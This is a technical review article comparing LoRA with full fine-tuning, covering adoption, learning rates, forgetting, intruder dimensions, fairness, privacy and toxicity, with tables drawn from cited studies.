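Many users download an open model and train it on their own material. For example, *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) tested an assistant that retrieves passages from technical documentation and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The researchers trained 20 LoRA adapters on two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. For each model, they tried five ranks from 4 to 64 and adapted either the query and value matrices or all four attention matrices. They set α to twice the rank, so the scaling stayed constant. Full fine-tuning would have required too much compute for such a search.

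Other customers use a hosted fine-tuning service such as Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025 and opened fully on 12 December, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). Customers choose an open model and supply the training code and data, while the company runs the computers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Tinker uses LoRA so that several training runs can share hardware. The largest model named at launch was a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, which takes about 470 GB at two bytes per parameter. With LoRA, many customers can train their own small matrices against one frozen copy, whereas full fine-tuning would need a separate copy for each customer. In July 2026 the company released an open model, Inkling. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language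 models, quotes the company's description of Inkling as a good base for customisation rather than the strongest model available.

Many adapters can continue to share one copy of the base model after training. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems for this, half of them from 2026. The paper on one of them, LoRAServe, describes a commercial service with more than a thousand adapters for one model in a single region. The five most popular adapters received over 70% of the requests, so an audit of those five would cover most of the traffic but could still miss a harmful adapter with few users.

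Phones and laptops have room for one language model but not a separate one for each feature. In June 2025, the software news site InfoQ (2025) reported that Google's tools for Android developers put a small LoRA adapter for each function, such as summarising, on top of a shared model called Gemini Nano. By August, Google (2025) was saying that engineers tested each feature in every supported language before deciding whether it needed an adapter.

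Apple took a similar approach with its own features in 2024 and then opened it to outside developers (*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, 2025). Apple's developer guide, *Foundation Models adapter training*, suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter takes about 160 MB and works with only one version of the base model, so developers had to train a new one whenever Apple updated the model.

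Apple has since withdrawn this option. The guide now states that the last version of the training software does not work with version 27 or later of Apple's operating systems. In June 2026 a developer asked about a replacement in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, and was told, without a reason, that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. The guide had already warned developers that retraining takes a lot of resources, and advised them to try better prompts first, or to let the model call outside tools.

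In image generation, people mostly use LoRA to teach a model a particular style, character or object. Hugging Face sampled 10,000 files from an image-model site outside its Hub and found that 7,111 were LoRAs, 95% of the PEFT files it could identify. Kliukovkin describes GenTD26, a public dataset from a commercial image service, in which users used 874 adapters over 24 days. The most popular 5%, about 44 adapters, accounted for 53.5% of uses. A single request can combine several adapters, so testing each one alone would not cover every image users can produce.

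### Why LoRA prevailed

People choose PEFT over full fine-tuning because it takes less computation. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning needs three large multiplications: one to compute the output, one to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and one to compute the gradient of the weights themselves. LoRA skips the third for frozen matrices and adds only a little work for the small matrices it trains, A and B. This saving explains why Thinking Machines reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation.

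But other PEFT methods also need few computing resources, and prompt tuning produces much smaller files. LoRA adds flexibility because users can keep the update separate for easy switching or merge it into the model for speed. Of the alternatives described earlier, only IA3 also allows both, but it can't change the model as much.

Hugging Face suggests that LoRA's popularity may be self-reinforcing, because LoRA appeared early and has the most tutorials and the widest support in other programs. For example, vLLM can load LoRA files but not those of other PEFT methods. In response, Hugging Face added a tool that converts some other adapters into LoRA. In a test on an image adapter, the conversion lowered similarity to the target object only from 0.702 to 0.694.

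Defaults and sample code probably have less influence on the detailed settings. The example in Hugging Face's documentation uses a rank of 16, the most common choice in the 2026 sample, but it adapts only the query and value matrices, while most published adapters change all seven. Users or their training programs evidently do not just copy the example.

LoRA also performs well enough that many users have little reason to switch. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports more than 3,000 experiments on 22 language and image tasks and concludes that LoRA can match or beat most of its variants when its settings are right. The learning rate mattered far more than the other settings. A new method can therefore appear to beat LoRA only because its developers tuned their own method more carefully.

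LoRA compares less favourably in Hugging Face's own benchmarks, which test every method on the same data and hardware. On school mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary LoRA scored 48.1%. Rank-stabilised LoRA, which differs mainly in how it scales the update, scored 53.2% with almost the same memory. Lily reached 54.9% but needed 25.6 GB of memory instead of 22.6 GB. In the image test, where the model learned to draw a particular toy cat, OFT beat LoRA on both similarity (0.708 against 0.697) and memory (9.0 GB against 10.0 GB). Hugging Face acknowledges that its settings may favour some methods, and the gap between the two versions of LoRA is larger than the gap between the better one and Lily. These results make LoRA a reasonable default but don't show that it is the best method.

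They also don't establish that LoRA always equals full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* says that PEFT methods don't guarantee equal performance. Thinking Machines reports a more optimistic result, but it sells a fine-tuning service based on LoRA. Its experiments are still useful evidence, though this commercial interest makes independent comparisons more valuable.

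### What publishers report about safety, bias and privacy

People who download an adapter file have good reason to ask whether its publisher tested it for harmful answers, bias or leaks of training data. Neither Taraghi and colleagues nor Kliukovkin counted how many publishers report such tests. Both censuses relied on configuration files, which hold technical settings. Publishers can describe safety tests in the model card, but Hugging Face doesn't enforce a standard format, and Taraghi and colleagues note that a card may omit even the base model or the training dataset.

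The training data is often hard to identify. The five public datasets that appeared most often in the 2024 census account for at most 1,018 of the 49,982 repositories, or 2%. The other publishers may have used less common datasets or private data, or left the dataset field blank, and the published totals don't separate these cases. When the source is missing, a downloader can't tell whose records the adapter might reveal.

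Companies that distribute or run adapters could do some of this checking themselves. In its guide, Apple told developers to evaluate their adapters for AI safety but left them to design the tests. None of the 62 serving systems that Kliukovkin reviewed addressed whether to admit an untrusted adapter.

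## What does a small update fail to learn, and what does it preserve?

At common settings, a model fine-tuned by updating only 0.5% of its parameters generally learns less from new data and loses less of what it knew before, as one would expect. Researchers call that loss forgetting, and they usually measure it on tasks unrelated to the fine-tuning data. But part of the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning comes from the learning rate, and some comes from what the model is trained to write.

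### Code and mathematics on Llama 2 7B

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues compared full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They applied LoRA to every attention and feed-forward matrix, set α to twice the rank and searched for the best learning rate for each method. They trained some models on raw text (continued pretraining), using up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. They trained others on questions with answers (instruction tuning), using 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics.

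To measure learning, they counted how many programming or school mathematics problems the model solved. To measure forgetting, they averaged its accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The table gives each method's best score on the target task and its score on the three unrelated tests late in training. LoRA has rank 256 except where marked.

| Training | Solved, LoRA | Solved, full | Unrelated tests, LoRA | Unrelated tests, full |
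|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% (rank 64) | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

Rank 256 is far above what most people use. After four passes through the code instructions, rank 64 reached only 41.7% and rank 16 only 35.8%. Lower ranks did less harm in mathematics, where rank 64 reached 62.4%, perhaps because English word problems are closer to the model's pretraining data. On a broad mixture of chat and other tasks, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning.

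A model that changes less will obviously forget less, but it is harder to tell whether LoRA forgets less for the same amount learned. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on code, while full fine-tuning had a slightly better one on mathematics instructions.

They also examined the weight changes that full fine-tuning makes. In continued pretraining on code, capturing 90% of the variation in those changes took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA typically uses. That may explain some of the gap, though a good low-rank solution could exist that full fine-tuning doesn't find.

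### When LoRA keeps up

Thinking Machines studied when LoRA starts to fall behind full fine-tuning. Its researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instructions and worked-out reasoning at ranks from 1 to 512, tuned the learning rate for every setting, and compared losses instead of test scores. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same loss curve. Lower ranks followed it for a while and then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed. The researchers interpret this as the adapter running out of capacity.

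A rough calculation shows when that should happen. Earlier experiments suggest that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. A language model's loss is around 1 bit per token, so a dataset contains at most about 1 bit per token to memorise. A rank-256 update to every matrix in Llama 2 7B has about 640 million parameters, enough to store about 1.3 billion bits, while the longest training runs on code used 20 billion tokens. Limited capacity could well explain the gap in continued pretraining. It is a poor explanation for the gap in code instruction tuning, where LoRA still fell well short even though a rank-64 update could store about 320 million bits and the dataset had only 73 million tokens.

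LoRA's performance also depends on which matrices it is applied to. Applying it only to the attention matrices worked less well than applying it only to the feed-forward matrices, even with about the same number of parameters (250 million against 240 million). Applying it to both was no better than applying it to the feed-forward matrices alone. Hu and colleagues' original choice of attention matrices alone therefore makes LoRA perform worse, and many later studies copied it. In some settings, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help.

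Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is just right or wrong, each answer supplies at most about 1 bit of information, however long it is. One experiment used roughly 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits at most. Rank-1 LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 3 million parameters, learned as well as full fine-tuning. This argument applies only to methods that learn from a single score at the end of each answer.

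### Why the best learning rate is higher

LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines estimated the ratio at 9.8 across 14 Llama and Qwen models. A study that uses the same rate for both will therefore probably undertrain LoRA or set the rate too high for full fine-tuning.

The way LoRA starts is part of the reason. In full fine-tuning, each output of a 4,096-wide matrix depends on 4,096 trained weights, whose many small, coordinated changes add up. At LoRA's first step, only B changes, so each output depends on just r trained numbers. The usual division by r then averages their contributions, so the same learning rate changes the output much less than in full fine-tuning.

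In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) analysed the best learning rate for very wide networks. Their theory predicts that if A starts at zero and B at random, and the update isn't divided by r, the best rate scales with width in the same way for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. In their test of this set-up on Llama 3.2 1B, the two best rates coincided. LoRA's higher best rate therefore comes from the standard set-up rather than from low rank itself.

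The ratio of ten remains unexplained. Chen and colleagues' theory implies that, in the standard set-up, the ratio grows with the square root of the model's width. Thinking Machines found no such growth and acknowledges that it has no adequate theory.

Variants of LoRA also need their own learning rates. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) explains that the best rate depends on how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, and each variant starts from or moves through different weights. But in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) reviewed 64 papers that proposed PEFT methods and found that only seven clearly documented choosing among at least three learning rates, on separate validation data, for both the new method and its main competing method.

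### Intruder dimensions

Two models can score alike on a task after their weights have changed in quite different ways. To see the difference, one can break a weight matrix into rank-1 pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of the matrix takes the part of the input that lies along the direction v, multiplies it by the number σ, and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. The directions u and v are called singular vectors, and the numbers σ are called singular values. The u's are all at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. Sorting the pieces from largest σ to smallest puts the matrix's strongest effects first.

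In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the strongest singular vectors before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made only small adjustments to them. LoRA often added a strong new one that resembled none of the old ones, which they named an intruder dimension. Formally, it is a singular vector of the tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base matrix is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Such a vector can exist even though the old directions span the whole space, because it can lean slightly towards many of them. For example, a vector that leans equally towards 4,096 perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 1/64, about 0.016, with each.

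"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" reports that RoBERTa models tuned with LoRA on six classification tasks had intruder dimensions, which are singular vectors with large singular values that are unlike any in the pretrained weights. Fully fine-tuned models with equivalent accuracy had almost none. In Llama 2 7B, intruder dimensions appeared at LoRA ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 update for mathematics had none.

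Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause forgetting by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama model tuned on mathematics, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning in most of their experiments, even at equal accuracy, but at high learning rates it produced many intruders and caused more forgetting.

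Later work supports the finding but shows that it varies widely between models. *VeFA* (2025) reports intruders in RoBERTa-large across six language tasks. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calculates how strong an update must be before an intruder appears in a given matrix. LoRA concentrates its change in a few directions, so one of them can cross the threshold, while full fine-tuning spreads its change over many directions and stays far below it. In rank-256 adapters, intruders appeared in none of OLMo 2's matrices, 8% to 17% of those in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and 91% of Mistral's. For updates of equal size, the matrices predicted to be over the threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as those under it.

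Li and colleagues compared six PEFT methods, including some designed to keep the singular values nearly unchanged, and found that preserving the original weights' geometry more closely did not reliably mean less forgetting. For all six methods, restoring the strongest of the original pieces reduced forgetting most on average. Ordinary LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. The experiment did not include full fine-tuning, so it provides evidence about where in the weights forgetting occurs, but not about whether LoRA causes more or less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

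Studies disagree about whether LoRA reduces forgetting when a model is trained on several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues merged each LoRA update into RoBERTa before starting the next task. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and the model lost its earlier skills faster than under full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting in BERT of 19.9% under full fine-tuning and 0.6% under LoRA. However, the LoRA models had less to forget, and they finished with a lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%.

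### Does LoRA forget less, or does a gentler rate?

Biderman and colleagues compared each method at the learning rate where it learned the new task best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, also included results from other learning rates and from intermediate points in training. In GPT-2, for every LoRA model they found a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They found the same with Llama 2 7B on mathematics. To achieve this, full fine-tuning had to use the same optimiser as pretraining, and often a lower learning rate. When they kept only the best learning rate for the new task, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result.

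Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, isolated the effect of the learning rate. They fine-tuned four models of 1 billion parameters on chat data and compared them at the same training loss. Models trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities, even though all the models fit the chat data equally well.

A smaller experiment in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It taught new knowledge to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning. On a broad knowledge test, each method gained 168 correct answers, while LoRA lost 176 and full fine-tuning lost 188. On medical questions, LoRA gained 193 and lost 286, while full fine-tuning gained 191 and lost 264.

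So LoRA is not the only way to preserve a model's old abilities. In practice it may still preserve more than full fine-tuning, because most users tune for the new task and never measure what the model lost. If they pick the learning rate with the best task score, the model is likely to forget more under full fine-tuning. To find settings that cause less forgetting, users have to test old abilities too.

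### A controlled comparison on prompt safety

The most carefully controlled comparison here is *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), which trained two 400-million-parameter models to label users' prompts as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right and can write text. Both had the same pretraining data and learned from the same 29,095 examples. LoRA used rank 16 on every attention and feed-forward matrix, for a total of 8.1 million parameters.

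The researchers ran most versions 15 times with different random seeds. They scored balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe ones. Before the runs, they decided to count the methods as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lay within ±2 percentage points.

| Model and output | Learning rates | LoRA | Full | Full minus LoRA |
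|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label | From earlier work | 82.6% | 84.6% | +2.06 points |
| Encoder, label | Tuned | 84.4% | 84.1% | −0.37 points |
| Decoder, label | From earlier work | 78.0% | 80.8% | +2.75 points |
| Decoder, written verdict | From earlier work | 78.7% | 81.3% | +2.65 points |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | From earlier work | 82.7% | 82.6% | −0.08 points |

LoRA trailed full fine-tuning on the encoder when both used learning rates taken from earlier work. The researchers then tried six rates for each method on separate validation data. The best rate for each was a quarter of the original, so the tenfold ratio between the two methods' rates held. Compared with the best rate, the original rate lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by 0.2. With tuned rates, the two methods were equivalent. LoRA's limited capacity could hardly have caused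 the earlier gap, since 29,095 yes-or-no labels contain at most 29,095 bits.

What the model had to produce also changed the result. Choosing a label through a small added classifier or writing the verdict as a word made little difference. But when the decoder also learned to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict, LoRA gained 4.0 points and caught up with full fine-tuning, which gained about 1.3, too little to distinguish from chance. The verdict comes first, so the reason can't influence it at test time, and the benefit must come from training.

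Alderete and colleagues then replaced the reasons with other text. A fixed sentence of the same length removed the whole gain, while reasons written for other prompts kept 60% of it when the prompts shared a label and 42% when they were drawn from any label. Part of the gain therefore depends on the reason being about its own prompt. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers did not tune the decoder's rates in the same way. Halving LoRA's rate raised the score of the version with only the verdict by 1.67 points. This would account for a good part of the 4.0-point gain if the version with reasons would not also improve at a lower rate.

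Models that were equally accurate on familiar prompts also differed widely on other prompts. With the original learning rates, the LoRA encoder wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless prompts that look harmful, and the fully fine-tuned encoder flagged 27.1%. Among decoders that wrote reasons, the LoRA model flagged 29.1% and the fully fine-tuned model 34.2%. These percentages varied widely between seeds, so neither gap is firm evidence about the method. A prompted model about twenty times larger flagged under 3%.

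### Two rival predictions

These results suggest two expectations about side effects. One is that a restricted update preserves the base model's good behaviour. If a chat model refuses harmful requests and the fine-tuning data contain none, disturbing the old weights less should leave more refusals intact. The restriction might also reduce memorisation. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *SOFT* that LoRA leaked less about its training data than full fine-tuning, but performed significantly worse.

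The rival expectation is that the update preserves the base model's faults, such as a tendency to produce toxic language, and underfits rare cases. As a simplified example of how underfitting could happen, suppose 950 people need one correction to the model's output and 50 need another. The two groups' inputs are at right angles, and so are their corrections, so a rank-1 update can make only one correction in full. If each uncorrected person adds 1 to the total error, correcting the outputs for the large group leaves an error of 50, while correcting them for the small group leaves 950. Training to reduce the total error will therefore correct the large group's outputs and leave the small group's unchanged. A rank-2 update can make both corrections in full.

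Both predictions can hold for the same model, since an update that leaves refusals unchanged may leave stereotypes unchanged too. If preservation explains a result, the LoRA model should behave more like its base than the fully fine-tuned model does, whether or not that is desirable. If underfitting explains it, the rare group should improve as the rank goes up, while the majority changes little. Both predictions assume that LoRA changes the model less than full fine-tuning does, but at a high enough learning rate it changes the model more.

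## Is LoRA less fair to some groups than full fine-tuning?

Ding and colleagues found that when LoRA and full fine-tuning perform a task equally well, neither is consistently less fair to particular groups. They compared the two methods on hate speech, photographs of faces, translation and business reviews. The main evidence against LoRA comes from *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, by Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024). In their tests, LoRA left more toxic language in a model than full fine-tuning did, and it widened some gaps in accuracy. However, they were training the models to be less toxic, so LoRA may have learned the task less well. Their accuracy tests also compared positive and negative reviews rather than groups of people.

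### Three measures that can disagree

Worst-group accuracy, demographic parity difference (DPD) and equalised odds difference (EOD) can each rank a different model best. DPD is the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions, and EOD is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

Suppose three hate-speech filters each check 100 posts about one religion, of which 40 are hateful, and 100 posts about another, of which 20 are hateful. In the table, the figure for the first religion comes first.

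| Filter | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Worst-group accuracy | DPD | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 40, 18 of 20 | 6 of 60, 8 of 80 | 90% | 0.16 | 0 |
| B | 38 of 40, 16 of 20 | 2 of 60, 2 of 80 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| C | 28 of 40, 18 of 20 | 2 of 60, 12 of 80 | 86% | 0 | 0.20 |

Each filter is the fairest by one measure. Filter C flags 30 posts about each religion, but only because it misses 12 hateful posts about the first and wrongly flags 12 harmless ones about the second.

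Ding and colleagues suggest demographic parity where the goal is equal representation, as in hiring or lending, and equalised odds where results should be equally good for everyone, as in medical diagnosis. They also apply demographic parity to hate speech. This makes sense only if hateful posts are about equally common for each group, and in the example they are not.

### What Ding and colleagues tested

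The researchers avoided training data that would teach a model to be fair, because they could learn little about ordinary fine-tuning from the results. They needed to train the model on another task and measure fairness as a side effect.

| Task | Base models | Data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging hate speech | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | Four sets of 6,081 to 13,976 short posts | Posts about different genders, races, religions or sexualities |
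| Classifying faces by gender or age | ViT-Base, Swin-v2-Large | UTK-Face photographs | People of different races |
| Translating Turkish into English | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | Sentences about people in various occupations | Pronouns that fit or defy a gender stereotype |
| Predicting the text of reviews | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and their chat versions | 50,000 reviews from Yelp, a site for rating businesses | Guesses that the author is male or female |

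The experiments on the two classification tasks used five random seeds, with a different random fifth of the data for testing each time. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on both the training and test data, though some tasks needed a higher rank.

LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar accuracy for nearly every group. Their worst-group accuracy and the gap between their best- and worst-served groups were also similar. LoRA's DPD and EOD were usually no worse than full fine-tuning's and sometimes better. On posts about religion, which method looked fairer could depend on whether the model was Llama 2 or Mistral.

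LoRA looked less fair than full fine-tuning with ViT-Base, an image model with 86 million parameters. It was less accurate at guessing the ages of Black people, the worst-served group, and in gender classification its EOD for Asian people was higher. Both disadvantages disappeared with Swin-v2-Large, a stronger model, when everything else stayed the same. By contrast, Tran and colleagues had found that the harm from pruning persisted across model sizes. Ding and colleagues therefore conclude that LoRA's fairness doesn't depend only on how few parameters it trains. They suspect that the quality of the base model matters, which is plausible, but two image models with different designs can't establish it. With this many groups and measures, a few gaps would also appear by chance. Even on ViT-Base, LoRA could look as fair as full fine-tuning in gender classification if judged by DPD instead of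 EOD.

If LoRA's limited capacity hurts small groups, those groups should do better as the rank rises. Ding and colleagues varied the rank from 0 to 768 on ViT-Base and up to 4,096 on the language models. These maximums equal the models' widths, so at the highest rank LoRA can represent any update to a square weight matrix. In face classification, accuracy and EOD hardly changed with rank. In translation, the fairness measures levelled off once the rank was high enough for good translations. Larger groups did not reliably get better results either, though accuracy on faces rose slightly with group size.

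This is evidence against the underfitting prediction, but the classification tasks were easy for LoRA. The largest set of posts has only 13,976 yes-or-no labels, far too few to exceed the capacity of even a rank-8 update to Llama 2. A harder task might still exceed LoRA's capacity and hurt small groups first.

LoRA and full fine-tuning were about equally well calibrated, including for the groups with the highest calibration error. More of LoRA's predicted probabilities fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, which Ding and colleagues interpret as a sign of overconfidence. But such predictions are overconfident only if they are wrong more often than their probabilities imply, and the overall calibration errors were low for both methods.

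They also tested membership inference on models with about the same training loss. Their main attack uses shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data that excludes the record being tested. If the target model is much more confident about that record than the shadow models are, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. LoRA was slightly more resistant than full fine-tuning on Swin-v2-Large, about equal on ViT-Base and slightly less resistant on the two language models. Small groups were not noticeably more exposed to the attack.

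However, all the shadow models were LoRA-tuned, so they probably imitated the fully fine-tuned targets less well. That could have weakened the attack on full fine-tuning and hidden an advantage for LoRA. Under a simpler attack that uses only the loss and needs no shadow models, LoRA was slightly more resistant than full fine-tuning on Llama 2 and about equally resistant on the other three.

### Gender bias and the token-bias problem

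Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator into English often has to guess. Ding and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Mistral on translations, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. When the translations had a balance of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical pronouns, both models used the two about equally often with either method. When the translations were all stereotypical, both models became heavily biased. Mistral was about as biased with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, while Llama 2 was less biased with LoRA. So the training data mattered much more than the method. LoRA's slower learning may have helped Llama 2 by limiting how much of the stereotype it learned.

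The experiment with reviews ran into a measurement problem. Ding and colleagues chose reviews with neutral ratings and no clear sign of the reviewer's gender, and trained the models to predict the text. They then gave the models prompts about the same reviews, including one that asked whether the reviewer could be male, with "Yes" and "No" as the options. The fully fine-tuned chat version of Llama 2 favoured "Yes" for 99.97% of the reviews, and the rank-256 LoRA version favoured "No" for 99.85%.

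The percentages were the same when the prompt asked whether the author could be female, so the two methods probably didn't produce opposite views about who writes reviews. Answering "Yes" to both questions is sensible, since either could be true, but answering "No" to both makes little sense. Each model probably tends to output one token whatever the question, which Ding and colleagues call token bias.

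Multiple-choice questions had the same problem. The LoRA model picked option A for 99.4% of reviews when A meant "male" and for 99.1% when A meant "female". Reordering the options or replacing the letters with numbers or emojis didn't reliably fix it.

For their main results, they instead compared the model's probabilities for "male" and "female" as the next word in an unfinished sentence, such as one ending "says a". Ideally, the model would favour each word for half of the reviews. The table shows the average distance from 50% over five sentence templates, calculated from the published percentages.

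| Base model | Before tuning | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 35 points | 35 points | 14 points | 20 points |
| Llama 2, chat | 39 points | 26 points | 19 points | 31 points |
| Mistral | 46 points | 28 points | 35 points | 13 points |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 35 points | 25 points | 25 points | 14 points |

LoRA is often closer to an even split than full fine-tuning, and neither LoRA rank is always better. But the template affects the results more than the tuning method does. The fully fine-tuned Llama 2 favoured "male" for 10% of the reviews with one template and for 97% with another. These averages are therefore weak evidence that LoRA reduces gender bias, and they don't suggest that it adds any.

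One way to avoid token bias is to examine the model's internal representations. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures how fine-tuning shifts these representations for different groups. In three model families, the shift was related to changes in bias scores under full fine-tuning, and the relationship was still visible under LoRA. The method still depends on bias tests of the model's output to show that the shift reflects a change in bias.

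### Toxicity that LoRA left in place

Das and colleagues tested whether LoRA can remove a fault the base model already has. They gave Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, an older open model, the beginnings of sentences about people of various genders and sexual orientations. Another language model, Tulu, identified the toxic completions and wrote five harmless alternatives to each. The researchers then tuned the original models on these alternatives and used Tulu to judge the new completions.

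The researchers tried LoRA at ranks 2, 4, 8, 32 and 64. At the lower ranks, the models kept most of their toxic behaviour, while full fine-tuning removed most of it. A version with prompts about race gave a similar result for OPT. The researchers also measured how far tuning had moved Llama 2's next-word probabilities. LoRA moved them further at higher ranks, but full fine-tuning moved them much further than LoRA did at any rank. The LoRA models stayed closer to their base model, as the preservation prediction implies, and they also kept its faults.

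In their other experiment, they looked for gaps in accuracy. They trained GPT-2, BERT and OPT to label IMDb film reviews and SST-2 sentences as positive or negative, after removing some examples of one class to make it a minority. The paper calls the two classes majority and minority groups and draws conclusions about underrepresented groups, but the experiment used no demographic information.

Everyone in a class has the same correct answer, so a perfect classifier would label all of one class positive and none of the other, which gives the worst possible DPD. EOD cannot be computed, because it compares people from different groups who have the same correct answer, and here there are none. The experiment therefore tests how LoRA handles unbalanced classes. A small demographic group could have a similar problem if its members needed different treatment from the majority, but the experiment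 doesn't test that.

The table gives the accuracy gap between the two classes in percentage points. The number in brackets is the difference in minority-class accuracy between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The balance labels are the paper's own.

| Model and data | Balance | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IMDb | 50/50 | 14.5 (3.4) | 13.4 (2.0) | 10.3 (0.8) | 11.2 |
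| GPT-2, IMDb | 25/75 | 7.8 (4.9) | 5.1 (2.3) | 3.4 (0.5) | 2.0 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 50/50 | 17.4 (1.8) | 19.5 (0.5) | 14.2 (0.9) | 8.8 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 25/75 | 11.5 (1.8) | 10.1 (0.9) | 7.5 (0.0) | 2.1 |
| OPT, IMDb | Both | 7.2 (1.9) | 5.9 (0.2) | 6.5 (0.1) | 5.9 |
| OPT, SST-2 | 50/50 | 6.9 (0.3) | 7.7 (0.7) | 7.7 (0.7) | 7.4 |
| OPT, SST-2 | 25/75 | 3.8 (0.7) | 3.9 (0.1) | 3.4 (0.1) | 3.4 |

The GPT-2 results on IMDb fit the underfitting prediction well. At rank 2, LoRA's accuracy on the minority class differed from that of full fine-tuning by 3.4 or 4.9 points, and by rank 64 the difference had nearly disappeared. In the other comparisons, the minority-class differences were all under 2 points. With OPT, LoRA and full fine-tuning produced about the same gap between the classes.

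In one odd case, GPT-2 on SST-2 in the 25/75 condition, LoRA at rank 64 and full fine-tuning were equally accurate on the minority class, but the gap between the classes was 7.5 points with LoRA and 2.1 with full fine-tuning. The difference must come from accuracy on the majority class, so it can't reflect harm to the minority class.

The figures for OPT on IMDb are identical in the 50/50 and 25/75 conditions, which is very unlikely to happen by chance and may be a copying error. The paper reports that imbalance widens the gaps, but all the other gaps for full fine-tuning are smaller under the 25/75 label than under 50/50, so the labels may not mean what they appear to mean.

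### Do the two papers conflict?

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ding and colleagues compared models that had learned a task equally well and looked for unfairness as a side effect. For Das and colleagues, removing toxicity was the task, so a LoRA model that is still toxic has failed to learn it. Earlier sections described several other cases in which LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning.

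The training settings make it likely that LoRA underfit. Das and colleagues give a single learning rate for the toxicity task, 0.00005, and mention no separate rate for LoRA. LoRA's best learning rate is usually about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a rate that suits full fine-tuning is probably much too low for LoRA. They also made only one pass through the data and updated the weights once per 256 examples, which gave LoRA few updates to make up for a low rate.

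A better learning rate can also make LoRA's results more consistent. When Alderete and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their LoRA encoder, it matched full fine-tuning, and the standard deviation across its runs fell from 1.99 points to 0.65. Das and colleagues generally trained each model once, so differences of a point or two in their table could be due to chance.

A well-tuned LoRA model might still be toxic. A fair test would choose the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning, train both models until they fit the harmless completions equally well, and compare their toxicity on new prompts. If the LoRA model were still more toxic, low rank would be a better explanation than undertraining. Toxicity did depend on rank at a fixed learning rate, so limited capacity may be part of the cause.

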